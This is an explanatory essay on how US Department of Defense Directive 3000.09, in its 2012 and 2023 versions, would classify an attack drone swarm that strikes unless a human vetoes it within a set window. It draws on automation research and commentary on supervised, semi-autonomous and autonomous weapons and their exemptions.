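# Attack Drone Swarms with a Human Veto under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09

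## Veto windows and the Pentagon's categories of autonomous weapon

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US military's policy on weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no help from a person. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and replaced the text in January 2023, and in June 2026 the White House ordered another rewrite. The policy sorts weapons into categories by what the human operator does, and weapons in some categories need extra approval from senior officials. A group of armed drones is hard to categorize if it announces each target to an operator and then attacks unless the operator objects in time.

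In one possible engagement, an operator sends a dozen armed drones to search a stretch of road behind enemy lines. The drones form an attack swarm, meaning that they coordinate with one another to find and strike targets, not to guard a base or a ship. One drone's camera picks up a shape under some trees, and onboard software classifies it as a self-propelled gun. The swarm assigns the attack to the best-placed drone. The operator's screen shows a picture, a label, a map position and a timer counting down from thirty seconds. The operator can press a button to call off the attack. If nobody presses it, the drone dives when the timer reaches zero.

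Those thirty seconds are the veto window, the set time between the announcement of an attack and the attack itself, during which an operator can stop it. Under an approval scheme, the drone would send the same picture of the vehicle but wait for the operator to say yes. The two designs behave differently when the operator doesn't respond. She may agree with the attack, be dealing with an alert from another drone, or not have received the message because of enemy jamming. A drone that needs approval won't attack in any of these cases, but one with a veto window will, unless the designers have added another rule, such as starting the timer only once the operator's console has confirmed receipt.

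### Exception, consent and the scale of automation

Engineers call the veto arrangement management by exception and the approval arrangement management by consent. Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007) defined both in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, a review of experiments in which one person controlled several unmanned vehicles. Under management by exception, they wrote, the automation acts on preset criteria and "only gives operators a chance to veto the automation's decision". They thought this could work well for shutting down a nuclear reactor close to going critical, but could be dangerous in military command, where the situation is far more uncertain, because of automation bias, the tendency of operators to rely on the machine and stop checking whether it is right.

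The two arrangements are adjacent levels on a scale that engineers have used for decades. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. Sheridan recalled in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that people then tended to think of a system as either automated or not, and the scale was an attempt to counter that view. Critics complained that it gave designers no guidance on how to use it. Sheridan replied that the original report was never meant to provide any.

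The scale has ten levels. In the version in Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, the computer offers no help at level 1 and ignores the human at level 10. At levels 2 to 4 it proposes courses of action, narrowing from a complete set at level 2 to just one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its proposal if the human approves. At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", which describes a veto window almost exactly. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the human.

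A veto (level 6) is therefore one step above approval (level 5) and one step below being told about the attack afterward. The scale only ranks the levels and does not measure the distance between them. For a weapon, the step from 5 to 6 seems large because the default outcome changes from no attack to attack. A single drone can also operate at several levels at once. It may fly itself at level 10, for example, but still need human approval before it fires. Cummings and Mitchell separated basic flying, navigation, and mission and weapons management, and criticized earlier researchers for assigning one level to all of them together.

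The usual reason for choosing level 6 for an attack is the operator's limited attention. Under an approval scheme, the operator must respond to every target, and a person watching many drones will fall behind. Cummings and colleagues compared earlier simulator studies and found that operators managed about four or five vehicles when they had to approve the automation's mission decisions. Operators managed eight to twelve only when designers had introduced management by exception for either the mission or the navigation.

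The figure of twelve is weaker support for a veto over attacks than it appears. It comes from a study of Tomahawk missiles in which, by Cummings and colleagues' coding, operators still had to approve the mission decisions. The designers had fully automated only the flying and navigation. The coding was also approximate, because Cummings and colleagues assigned the levels of automation after the fact, to experiments that other researchers had mostly designed for other purposes.

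Cummings and Mitchell built a veto window and tested it with twelve participants, most of them students, reservists in training or serving military personnel. Each participant supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defenses. Three participants used each of four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons automatically once a drone had reached its assigned target within its time slot. A box that appeared up to thirty seconds before each arming and each firing let the participant veto the action. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by text message during the mission, so a participant who missed the message or failed to act on it would destroy a target the commanders no longer wanted destroyed.

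Participants made that mistake eight times, seven of them in the busier of two test sessions. The group with the veto box did better than the others on questions about what was currently happening, but destroyed more cancelled targets than the groups with the two intermediate versions. Cummings and Mitchell read this as automation bias, and concluded that management by exception may not be feasible where a wrongly released weapon would have severe consequences. The evidence for that is thin, because the difference between the versions was not statistically significant, and the participants who did everything by hand also made more of these errors than the intermediate groups. The effect of workload was significant, and is more useful to anyone designing a swarm that may announce several targets within a minute.

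Unlike the swarm on the road, the simulated drones had initial targets that planners assigned before launch. This difference matters a good deal for the Pentagon's categories. The software decided when to fire, and the participants could veto that decision, but the software did not search for targets.

### What the directive is and whom it binds

A Pentagon directive is an internal policy document, not an act of Congress. Under the department's own rules, which the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sets out, a directive establishes policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority within the department, and it leaves procedures to lesser documents. The Secretary or the Deputy Secretary normally has to approve it. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, approved the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09. (The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since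 an executive order of September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains, which is why both names turn up in its documents.)

A Department of Defense directive binds only the armed services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations around the world, and the department's agencies. To direct the public or another part of the government, the department has to use the Code of Federal Regulations, the published body of federal rules. Directive 3000.09 therefore affects drone makers mainly through their customer, the Pentagon, which cannot properly field a weapon that falls short of the policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. Police forces and border agencies are also outside the directive, and Human Rights Watch found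 no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies within the department to the design, development, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether lethal or non-lethal, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance and anything that is not a weapon system. The policy therefore covers the armed drones in an attack swarm but not an unarmed scout drone flying alone.

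The directive does not forbid any of the weapons it covers. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote it, has tried to correct the belief that it bans autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also argued that it does not regulate research, prototyping or experiments. This is true of the senior review, which requires approval from three top officials only before formal development and again before fielding. It is harder to reconcile with the paragraph on coverage, which explicitly names design, development and testing. The safest reading is probably that a laboratory may build and fly an experimental swarm without those officials' approval, while the general requirements on design and testing apply to any swarm that is meant to become a real weapon.

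### The definitions

The Department of Defense considers a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator, meaning a person who operates a platform or weapon system. The definition does not require sophisticated software, so a crude weapon can meet it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys enemy radars, arguably does.

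An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. Adding an override does not move a weapon out of the autonomous category, because the Pentagon's definition of that category expressly includes weapons that an operator can override but that "can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation". An override can still affect whether a weapon needs senior review, since the Pentagon exempts certain supervised defensive weapons under a provision it first wrote in 2012 and widened in 2023.

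The definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon requires neither a countdown nor an announcement of targets. A weapon with a live video feed and an abort switch could meet it without announcing anything. A thirty-second timer might not be enough, because the weapon could still fail the definition if its operators had no real means of stopping the strike before the harm was done.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This definition describes what the weapon is intended to do, while the definition of an autonomous weapon system describes what it is capable of doing. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may detect, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, decide when to fire and guide the weapon to the target,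 so long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select. The category also includes "fire and forget" homing missiles, whose seekers find the target after launch. The crew relies on tactics to make it likely that nothing else is in the seeker's view when it switches on.

A weapon's category therefore depends almost entirely on target selection, which the department defines as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets "for engagement". When the drone over the road spots a shape and labels it a self-propelled gun, it has not necessarily selected a target in this sense, because semi-autonomous weapons may do that too. Selection happens when someone or something singles the vehicle out for attack. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, people had largely done this before the drones took off, and the software chose only when to fire, which a semi-autonomous weapon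 is allowed to do. A veto window can evidently be combined with quite different divisions of labor between people and software.

An operator can select a specific target group instead of individual vehicles. The group must be discrete, and the department's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a type, such as one model of tank. Sending drones after a column that a scout has just photographed therefore counts as selecting a specific target group, but sending them to destroy any tank in a valley does not.

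The line between those two orders is blurry. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, because the department has not explained how tightly bounded a group must be or how long a selection lasts once the group has broken up. This is a common problem for a swarm that takes time to reach its targets, and a weapon could leave the semi-autonomous category in mid-flight without any change to its software.

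### In the loop and on the loop

Much public discussion uses the human's place in a decision "loop" instead of these definitions. The Congressional Research Service equates a human "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. It equates "on the loop" with supervised weapons, where the operator watches and can halt an attack, and "out of the loop" with full autonomy. In these terms, an approval scheme puts the human in the loop and a veto window puts the human on the loop.

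The directive has two main categories, semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and supervised weapons belong to the second. The match with the three phrases is handy but misleading in one way, because three phrases in a row suggest that supervised weapons are a separate category between the other two.

The same drone can have an operator on the loop or in the loop, depending on how it is used. Anduril, an American defense company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which would put the operator in the loop. Just Security concluded that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous one. A drone's name or list of abilities is therefore not enough to determine its category.

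Horowitz would drop the loop language. The words "human in the loop" do not appear in the directive, and he says the drafters left them out on purpose. In his view, they suggest constant human oversight of each shot, which even many ordinary weapons lack, and draw attention away from the commander who authorized the use of force. His objection is fair for missiles that nobody can recall after launch. For a swarm with a veto window, the distinction between "in" and "on" the loop cannot replace the directive's definitions, but it is still useful because it marks whether an attack needs a human's approval or goes ahead unless a human vetoes it.

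An attack swarm with a human veto announces each target and strikes unless an operator objects in time. How does Directive 3000.09 classify such a swarm, and what approval does the swarm need as a result? Does the chance to object give operators and commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the directive requires of every such weapon but does not define?

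## The 2012 directive: supervised weapons for local defense

In the spring of 2011 the Pentagon convened a group of officers and civilian officials to write its first policy on autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, then a policy analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that he led the group. The work took eighteen months. According to *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones* (2013), a news item in the journal *Industrial Robot*, people from the Joint Staff, the acquisitions office, the general counsel's office, the armed services and the research community took part. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, signed the directive on November 21, 2012.

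The directive's stated aim was to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", meaning uses of force that harm people or damage objects the operators did not mean to target, or that cause more collateral damage than the law of war and the commander's intent allow. Carter (2022) described a more personal form of this worry in *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. He had pictured himself in front of news cameras the morning after an airstrike killed bystanders, telling reporters that the machine did it. He thought people would rightly find that answer immoral.

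In the summer of 2012, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had urged it to use autonomy more aggressively, as the Federation of American Scientists noted when the directive came out. Developers had met resistance inside the military for years. Mark Gubrud, a critic of autonomous weapons, describes one example in *US killer robot policy*, an essay published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. At a 2003 meeting, senior Navy and Pentagon lawyers assumed that robots could not tell civilians from combatants, and doubted that they could ever approve an autonomous weapon.

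The directive gave developers a way past that objection. David Ochmanek, the official who explained the policy to the press, said it was not meant to discourage anyone from building an autonomous weapon, but that anyone who tried would face a rigorous review. He added that no such program existed at the time. Scharre compares the scheme to a traffic light with no red, because it banned no type of weapon outright. Weapons that used autonomy in ways the military already accepted got a green light, so only the normal purchasing rules applied to them. Anything new got a yellow light and went to senior officials for review.

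### What the exemption covered

Paragraph 4.c of the 2012 text allowed three kinds of weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons could use any kind of force. Autonomous weapons could use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a radar. Supervised autonomous weapons could use lethal force, but only under the conditions in paragraph 4.c.(2), the original local-defense exemption. A weapon had to meet all of those conditions except the last two, of which it had to meet only one.

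The first condition was human supervision, which excluded any autonomous weapon that no one could override. Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile that turns on its seeker after launch, finds a target with computer vision and flies at it, without anyone being able to override it. If such a missile counted as autonomous, it would not meet this condition.

The exemption also left out weapons that select humans as targets. A sentry gun that fired by itself at soldiers crossing a border would have needed the senior review, even with a guard watching it closely. (Journalists described South Korea's SGR-A1 border gun this way in 2007, but its maker, Samsung, later said that it could not fire automatically.) The condition covered only what the weapon selected as a target, so an exempt weapon could still hurt people. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, explains that the permitted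 targets are objects such as aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles. Aircraft and vehicles often have people inside. John Canning, a Navy scientist, had earlier proposed a similar split, with robots free to attack equipment but not people, and Gubrud pointed out that an attacker often cannot hit equipment without risking people.

The weapon also had to be for "local defense". The directive's glossary does not define the phrase, and the text sets no distance, but the purpose of the defense had to be "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", which means stopping something already on its way. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief when Scharre interviewed him, described sitting in Israel in a tank fitted with Trophy, a system that automatically shoots down incoming rockets, while his hosts fired a rocket-propelled grenade close by. Trophy intercepted it. Kendall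 then wondered about having the tank automatically shoot back at the launch point. He could see the case for it, since return fire might prevent a second shot. But on the plain wording of the 2012 text, firing at the person who launched the grenade is not interception.

The attack also had to be either time-critical, leaving too little time for a human to approve each shot, or a saturation attack, with more missiles or aircraft than the crew could deal with one by one. Kendall had served in Army air defense during the Cold War with the Hawk missile system. His unit never used the system's automatic mode, but he could imagine an extreme situation in which a crew with fractions of a second to decide would have to switch it on. The exemption did not cover a commander who wanted autonomy for convenience or to save on operators.

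Finally, the weapon had to provide either "static defense of manned installations" or "onboard defense of manned platforms". The first covers places such as bases, and the second covers crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles. Both required people to be present, which Scharre explains put them close enough to control the weapon physically, for instance by shutting it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Putting the same defensive gun on a boat without a crew would have required senior approval under the 2012 text, a restriction that the Pentagon loosened in 2023. Read strictly, the text also left out forces such as an infantry patrol in open country, which is neither an installation nor a platform.

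### Why ship and base defenses fitted

These conditions roughly described weapons the United States already had. One was Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft at close range. A sailor normally controls it directly. If more threats arrive than the sailor can track, the sailor can switch on an automatic mode, in which the gun picks and engages targets faster than a person could. The targets are objects, the attack is already under way, and the crew is aboard the ship that the gun defends.

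Scharre uses Aegis, the combat system on many Navy warships, as the example for this whole class of weapon. It fits for the same reasons, as long as the crew uses its automatic functions to defend the ship. Patriot, the Army's air and missile defense system, counts as static defense of an installation when a battery protects a fixed base. A battery moving up with advancing troops fits that category less clearly. The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 had already shown that meeting the conditions did not guarantee safety.

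The 2012 directive covered Patriot like any other weapon with autonomous functions, including the general requirements on testing and human judgment. Such supervised systems were exempt only from the extra approval. Some early reporting wrongly put these weapons outside the policy. The *Industrial Robot* item, for example, excluded Patriot because people supervise it.

Even the directive's critics had few objections to this exemption. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) compared the exempt weapons to Phalanx, to a land-based system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, and to Israel's Iron Dome. The organization wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons but not on these defenses, which it thought were better described as automatic because they carry out a programmed sequence in a structured setting.

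### The attack swarm under the same conditions

The swarm searching a road behind enemy lines for armored vehicles could meet the first two conditions. It is supervised if the thirty-second veto window gives the operator a real chance to stop the strike. That depends on the radio link, how many alerts arrive at once and what the operator can see, but a good design might manage it. The self-propelled gun under the trees is equipment, so the swarm is not selecting humans as targets, even though a crew may be inside. A swarm that also hunted infantry would fail the second condition.

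It fails every requirement after that. The drones are not defending a place near them, and the gun under the trees is not an incoming attack they could intercept. If the gun were shelling American troops, the strike would be urgent, but the drone would be destroying the gun rather than intercepting its shells, which is Kendall's return-fire problem again. The drones are also not protecting a base or mounted on anything with a crew.

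The veto window helps with only one of the conditions, supervision. Even if designers doubled it to a minute, added a second operator and improved the video feed, the swarm would still be an offensive weapon far from anything it could be said to defend. Under the 2012 text, the same drones, with the same software and countdown, would have a fair claim to the exemption if their mission were to launch from inside a staffed air base and defend it against incoming attack drones, although thirty seconds might be too long to wait.

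### Outside the limits: a review and not a ban

Paragraph 4.d required senior review for weapons outside the three exempt kinds of use. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve such a weapon. Assuming it counted as autonomous, the attack swarm would have gone to these officials, who could have approved it.

The 2012 directive still applied after a weapon entered service. It made the commanders of the combatant commands responsible for ensuring that nobody used or modified a weapon in a way that took it outside the exempt uses without specific approval. For example, a commander could not take drones the Pentagon had bought for base defense, load new software and send them to find and attack targets along a road under the original exemption.

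Many people nevertheless took the directive to require a human "in the loop". Gubrud recalled in a 2015 essay that *Wired*'s headline on the policy was that a human would always decide when a robot kills you. Reason ran a similar headline, *Pentagon Says Armed Drones Will Always Be Under Human Control*. Human Rights Watch, which had plainly read the text closely, still credited the directive with a basic requirement for a human in the loop in decisions to use lethal force.

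Senior officers made the same mistake years later. Gregory Allen collected examples in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 analysis for CSIS, a Washington research institute. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said the department lacked the authority to take humans out of the loop, and that existing policy required a human to authorize the engagement at some point in the decision cycle. Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said he thought current policy required a human in the decision for any lethal effect against another person. Allen wrote that Pelini was "simply wrong", because neither the directive nor any other department policy contained such a requirement.

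Allen is right about the text. Pelini, the colonel in charge of requirements for counter-drone weapons, was partly right, because a weapon with no supervision would have needed special approval. But he believed the rules also forbade supervised weapons, which engage incoming drones by themselves while an operator stands ready to stop them. The directive expressly allowed these, and they are close to the central case of the exemption.

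The Pentagon itself probably caused part of the confusion. Carter wrote that when people asked him, as secretary of defense, whether there would be autonomous lethal weapons, he answered no. The department would not use "truly autonomous systems" to apply lethal force. Yet the directive he had signed let three officials approve that use. In the same essay he rejected the phrase "man in the loop" as technically ignorant, since such machines are meant to work faster than people and often without contact with them. His "no" is best read as a forecast of what the department would choose to do, and nothing in the 2012 text required his successors to follow it.

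The way the directive worked in practice reinforced the impression of a ban. Kendall told Scharre that no weapon had ever been autonomous enough to trigger the review. But the military did operate autonomous weapons under the directive's own definition, which includes supervised weapons such as Phalanx in its automatic mode. Breaking Defense's *Updated autonomous weapons rules coming for the Pentagon* (2022) was therefore wrong to report that the military had none.

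A related misreading treated the directive as a moratorium. Human Rights Watch called it one "in effect", with the possibility of waivers, and worried that it would lapse, because it was due to expire in November 2022 unless the Department of Defense renewed it. A Pentagon spokesman told Gubrud that the expiration date was routine and that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything". In May 2017 the department issued a revision that it described as administrative. The revision removed the expiration clause but did not change the wording of the limits on local defense.

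Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon both accepted that a lethal autonomous weapon outside the exemption needed three senior approvals. Human Rights Watch described this requirement as a prohibition with a loophole, while Scharre described it as a procedure for approving or rejecting such weapons. The directive's wording supports Scharre's description, because paragraph 4.d sets out who must approve a weapon and contains no presumption that they should refuse.

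### When the radio link fails

A company that wanted to avoid the review for its attack swarm could also argue that the swarm was semi-autonomous. Semi-autonomous weapons had no local-defense limits, but the 2012 text set a special rule for those aboard or integrated with unmanned platforms, which include armed drones. Designers had to ensure that if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not "autonomously select and engage" any target or specific target group that an authorized operator had not already selected.

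If an operator sends a drone to attack a particular gun and the enemy then jams the link, the 2012 directive allows the drone to continue and destroy that gun. The drone may not attack a second gun it detects nearby, even if its software identifies that gun with high confidence. T. K. Adams, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, had argued in 2001 that enemies would disrupt the links to remotely operated weapons and that full autonomy would be needed as a fallback. Under the directive, a drone with that fallback could not qualify as semi-autonomous.

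An approval scheme easily satisfies the rule, but a simple veto window does not, because a drone that loses its link during the countdown will still attack a target that no operator selected, which is almost exactly what the drafters wanted to prevent.

Designers could fix that defect by requiring confirmed receipt before the timer starts and cancelling the attack if the link drops before the timer reaches zero. The swarm would then not attack while jammed. Designers would still have to explain how an operator who says nothing over a working link has selected a target, which the lost-communications rule does not address.

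The rule applied only to semi-autonomous weapons. Oddly, this exempted a swarm that its makers openly presented as autonomous, though such a swarm faced the senior review instead. Both kinds of weapon had to complete their engagements in a time consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators, or else break off or seek more input from a person. A swarm that kept attacking through an hour of jamming might well have violated that requirement, but only if its commander had not intended it to continue.

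### Early criticism and the replies

In his 2013 essay "Full speed ahead", Gubrud argued that the directive overrode the military's reluctance about autonomous weapons and showed manufacturers that the Pentagon was serious about buying them. He thought the weakest part of the policy was the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon only had to select the target, and the directive did not explain what selecting one involved. Gubrud asked whether a spoken OK or a gesture would be enough. He wrote that a weapon that needed only this would take at most a trivial modification to work without it.

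The rule on modifying weapons in service partly answers Gubrud's concern, since commanders needed approval before making such a change. But the rule covered only authority, and his concern was also technical, as he mentioned that a hack might be enough to make the change.

Gubrud's best example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. In the manufacturer's promotional video, the missile steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, and identifies its target among the nearby ships, all without contact with a person. Gubrud asked officials in 2013 whether this made it an autonomous weapon, and they did not answer. John Markoff of the *New York Times* later confirmed that the Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous.

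Scharre and Horowitz replied that the human's decision is what matters. They defined a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only the targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged", regardless of how the weapon then finds them. They pointed to a German torpedo of the Second World War that homed in on the noise of ships' propellers. If such weapons count as autonomous, they argued, militaries have had autonomous weapons for so long that the debate is a fuss over nothing. Gubrud answered that the fuss is about the future, and that the new definition was unofficial and clarified very little.

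Gubrud's argument about the missile is more convincing, because a human decision to attack a ship somewhere ahead leaves much for the software to determine. But the reply from Scharre and Horowitz is more useful for judging a veto window than he allowed. Their test is whether a human has decided to attack the specific target. An operator who was busy with another alert has made no decision about the gun under the trees, so by the drafters' own account, the swarm that attacks it is acting as an autonomous weapon.

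Human Rights Watch instead questioned how much supervision is enough. Its term "fully autonomous weapons" included those that technically had a human on the loop but with supervision so limited that the human was effectively out of it. It also asked whether one operator managing a dozen such weapons could meet the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The 2012 text didn't resolve this. Scharre told C4ISRNET for *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019) that the directive set out a process for reviewing weapons but did not settle the department's overall policy on autonomy and human control.

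Kendall would have been one of the three officials deciding on the swarm, and he admitted to Scharre that the key terms were undefined. He wondered whether the human should intervene at the moment of attack or earlier, by accepting the rules the machine would use to identify something as hostile. "I think we're going to have to sort through all that," he said.

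## The 2023 directive: new wording and wider exemptions

Pentagon rules require officials to update or cancel a directive within ten years, so the 2012 text was due for replacement. The new directive took effect on January 25, 2023. It is 24 pages long, up from 15, but officials described the changes as minor. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official Pentagon news story, quoted an unnamed official who called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, called it "not a major policy change" in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, and said it did not change the approval requirements.

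That is true of most weapons, but not all. A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from enemy missiles needed three senior approvals under the 2012 text but needs none under the 2023 text.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the category | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Permitted targets | Any except humans | "Materiel targets" |
| Defending bases | Static defense of "manned installations" | Also networked defense by weapons located elsewhere |
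| Defending crewed ships and vehicles | Onboard defense | Onboard or networked defense |
| Defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt if supervised and aimed at equipment |
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt, with a lost-communications rule for those on unmanned platforms | Exempt only if they have no autonomous mode; no lost-communications rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other constraints |
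| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" proper function | "Provide sufficient confidence" of it |

### Operators, equipment and networks

The change from "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised" matters less than it seems to because, as Scharre points out, the directive defines an operator as a person. The 2012 glossary did too, so the phrase "human operator" was already redundant. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argues instead that deleting "human" changes the definition of an autonomous weapon, given how autonomous technology is developing.

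The 2012 directive defined an operator as someone who operates a weapon system, and the 2023 directive changed this to someone who operates "a platform or weapon system". A person who only flies a drone therefore counts as an operator even if a colleague controls its warhead. The rest of the definition of a supervised weapon stayed the same.

"Materiel" is the military's word for equipment, and Scharre thinks this change did not alter the substance either. The 2012 text had already used "materiel targets" in its separate exemption for jamming and other non-lethal attacks, so the Pentagon was applying an existing term to the supervised weapons. The exemption does not protect people inside the equipment, as Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, pointed out about enemy tanks in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*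 (2023). His criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the 2012 text.

The 2023 directive now allows an exempt weapon to be located away from what it defends. It permits "networked defense", and for bases it specifies that the weapon need not be "co-located with the installation". A launcher on one island could therefore protect an airfield on the next, and one ship's automatic missiles could protect another ship. The old wording kept people within reach of the weapon, but an operator supervising a distant launcher may be able to stop it only through the network.

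The 2023 directive kept the other conditions for defending bases and crewed platforms. The weapon must still be for "local defense" and must intercept time-critical or saturation attacks. "Local" is an awkward word for a weapon that can be away from what it defends, and neither the 2012 glossary nor the 2023 one defines it. The most natural reading is that the fighting must be local to the defended base or ship, wherever the launcher is.

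Breaking Defense reported that if the network fails and no supervisor is on site, "the weapon is still allowed to fire". The directive contains no such permission. To qualify for the exemption, a weapon's design must let operators intervene even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. A launcher that keeps firing after its only supervisor loses contact would have trouble meeting that requirement. But the reporter had found a real weakness, because the directive does not expressly require designers to make such a launcher not fire when contact is lost. The Pentagon left them free to meet the requirement with a backup link or a guard beside the launcher instead.

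### Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles

Paragraph 1.2.d.(3), which is entirely new, exempts supervised autonomous weapons that attack equipment in order to defend "remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels" deployed on operations. Scharre's example is the Aegis combat system, which the Navy could now put on an uncrewed ship without special approval.

He also noticed that the paragraph lacks the phrase "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", which appears in the exemption for bases and crewed platforms. Without it, the weapon does not have to stay near what it protects or be intercepting anything, and the threat does not have to be too fast or too numerous for a person to handle.

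This produces a strange result for the return-fire problem that Kendall, the former acquisition chief, had considered in Israel. The Pentagon gave weapons more freedom to return fire when they protect machines than when they protect soldiers. Suppose an enemy vehicle fires a missile at an American tank, and the tank's automatic defenses shoot the missile down. If the tank has a crew, the exemption doesn't cover destroying the launch vehicle, because that is not interception. If the tank is uncrewed, its supervised weapon could arguably destroy the launch vehicle as well and remain exempt, since that would help defend the tank.

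A malfunctioning gun on an empty boat doesn't endanger a crew, which might justify letting the boat operate without people nearby. But it doesn't explain why the gun no longer has to be responding to an attack. The omission of this requirement doesn't look accidental, because it recurs in the flow chart that the Department of Defense included to help officials decide whether a weapon needs senior review. The chart's question about crewed platforms and bases mentions time-critical or saturation attacks, but its question about uncrewed vehicles does not.

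Kallenborn thought the new paragraph made autonomous weapons much easier to use. "The word 'defending' is doing a ton of work," he told Breaking Defense. He argued that in enemy territory, almost any weapon could count as defending the drone that carries it. He imagined a robot dog carrying supplies, with an autonomous cannon for self-defense. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them, and nobody would have needed senior approval to build it.

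The text partly supports Kallenborn. The paragraph does not require the tanks to have fired first, or even noticed the robot. But the cannon must be supervised, so an operator has to be able to stop it in time, which his example leaves out. The cannon's purpose must also be to defend the robot. The 2023 text keeps the rule that commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exempt role, so a commander would need that approval to send the robot out to hunt tanks.

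The directive gives officials little help with the many cases between a robot that returns fire and one that seeks out targets. It does require the Pentagon's purchasing rules to make officials record why they consider a weapon exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre welcomed this because the 2012 text had not required anyone to check whether a weapon needed the review. But the directive does not require officials to publish their reasons. The developers of an attack swarm would also have an interest in reading "defending" broadly, because their drones are themselves uncrewed vehicles.

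Officials said little in public about the exemption for uncrewed vehicles. The Department of Defense's press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, listed requirements and did not mention any wider exemptions. In a public interview transcribed in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Horowitz gave the example of an exempt weapon that protects an American base from many missiles at once. In 2025 he described the exemptions as covering the defense of bases and ships, along with non-lethal systems. None of these accounts mentioned the exemption for uncrewed vehicles. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) did list it, among technologies it called "more defensive in nature".

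### One autonomous mode is enough

In the same revision, the Pentagon narrowed the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. The 2012 exemption depended on how the military intended to use the weapon. A developer could argue that a drone with an autonomous setting still qualified if units intended to leave that setting off. The 2023 exemption covers only semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone no longer qualifies if it normally waits for approval but can be set to pick and attack targets by itself.

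A weapon that loses the semi-autonomous exemption because it has an autonomous mode may still qualify for another, so Scharre slightly overstates the rule when he writes that such a weapon must now go through review. Patriot and Aegis, the two systems he mentions, both have autonomous modes but stay exempt when they defend a base or a crewed ship under supervision. Offensive weapons have no second exemption, so the new rule affects them much more.

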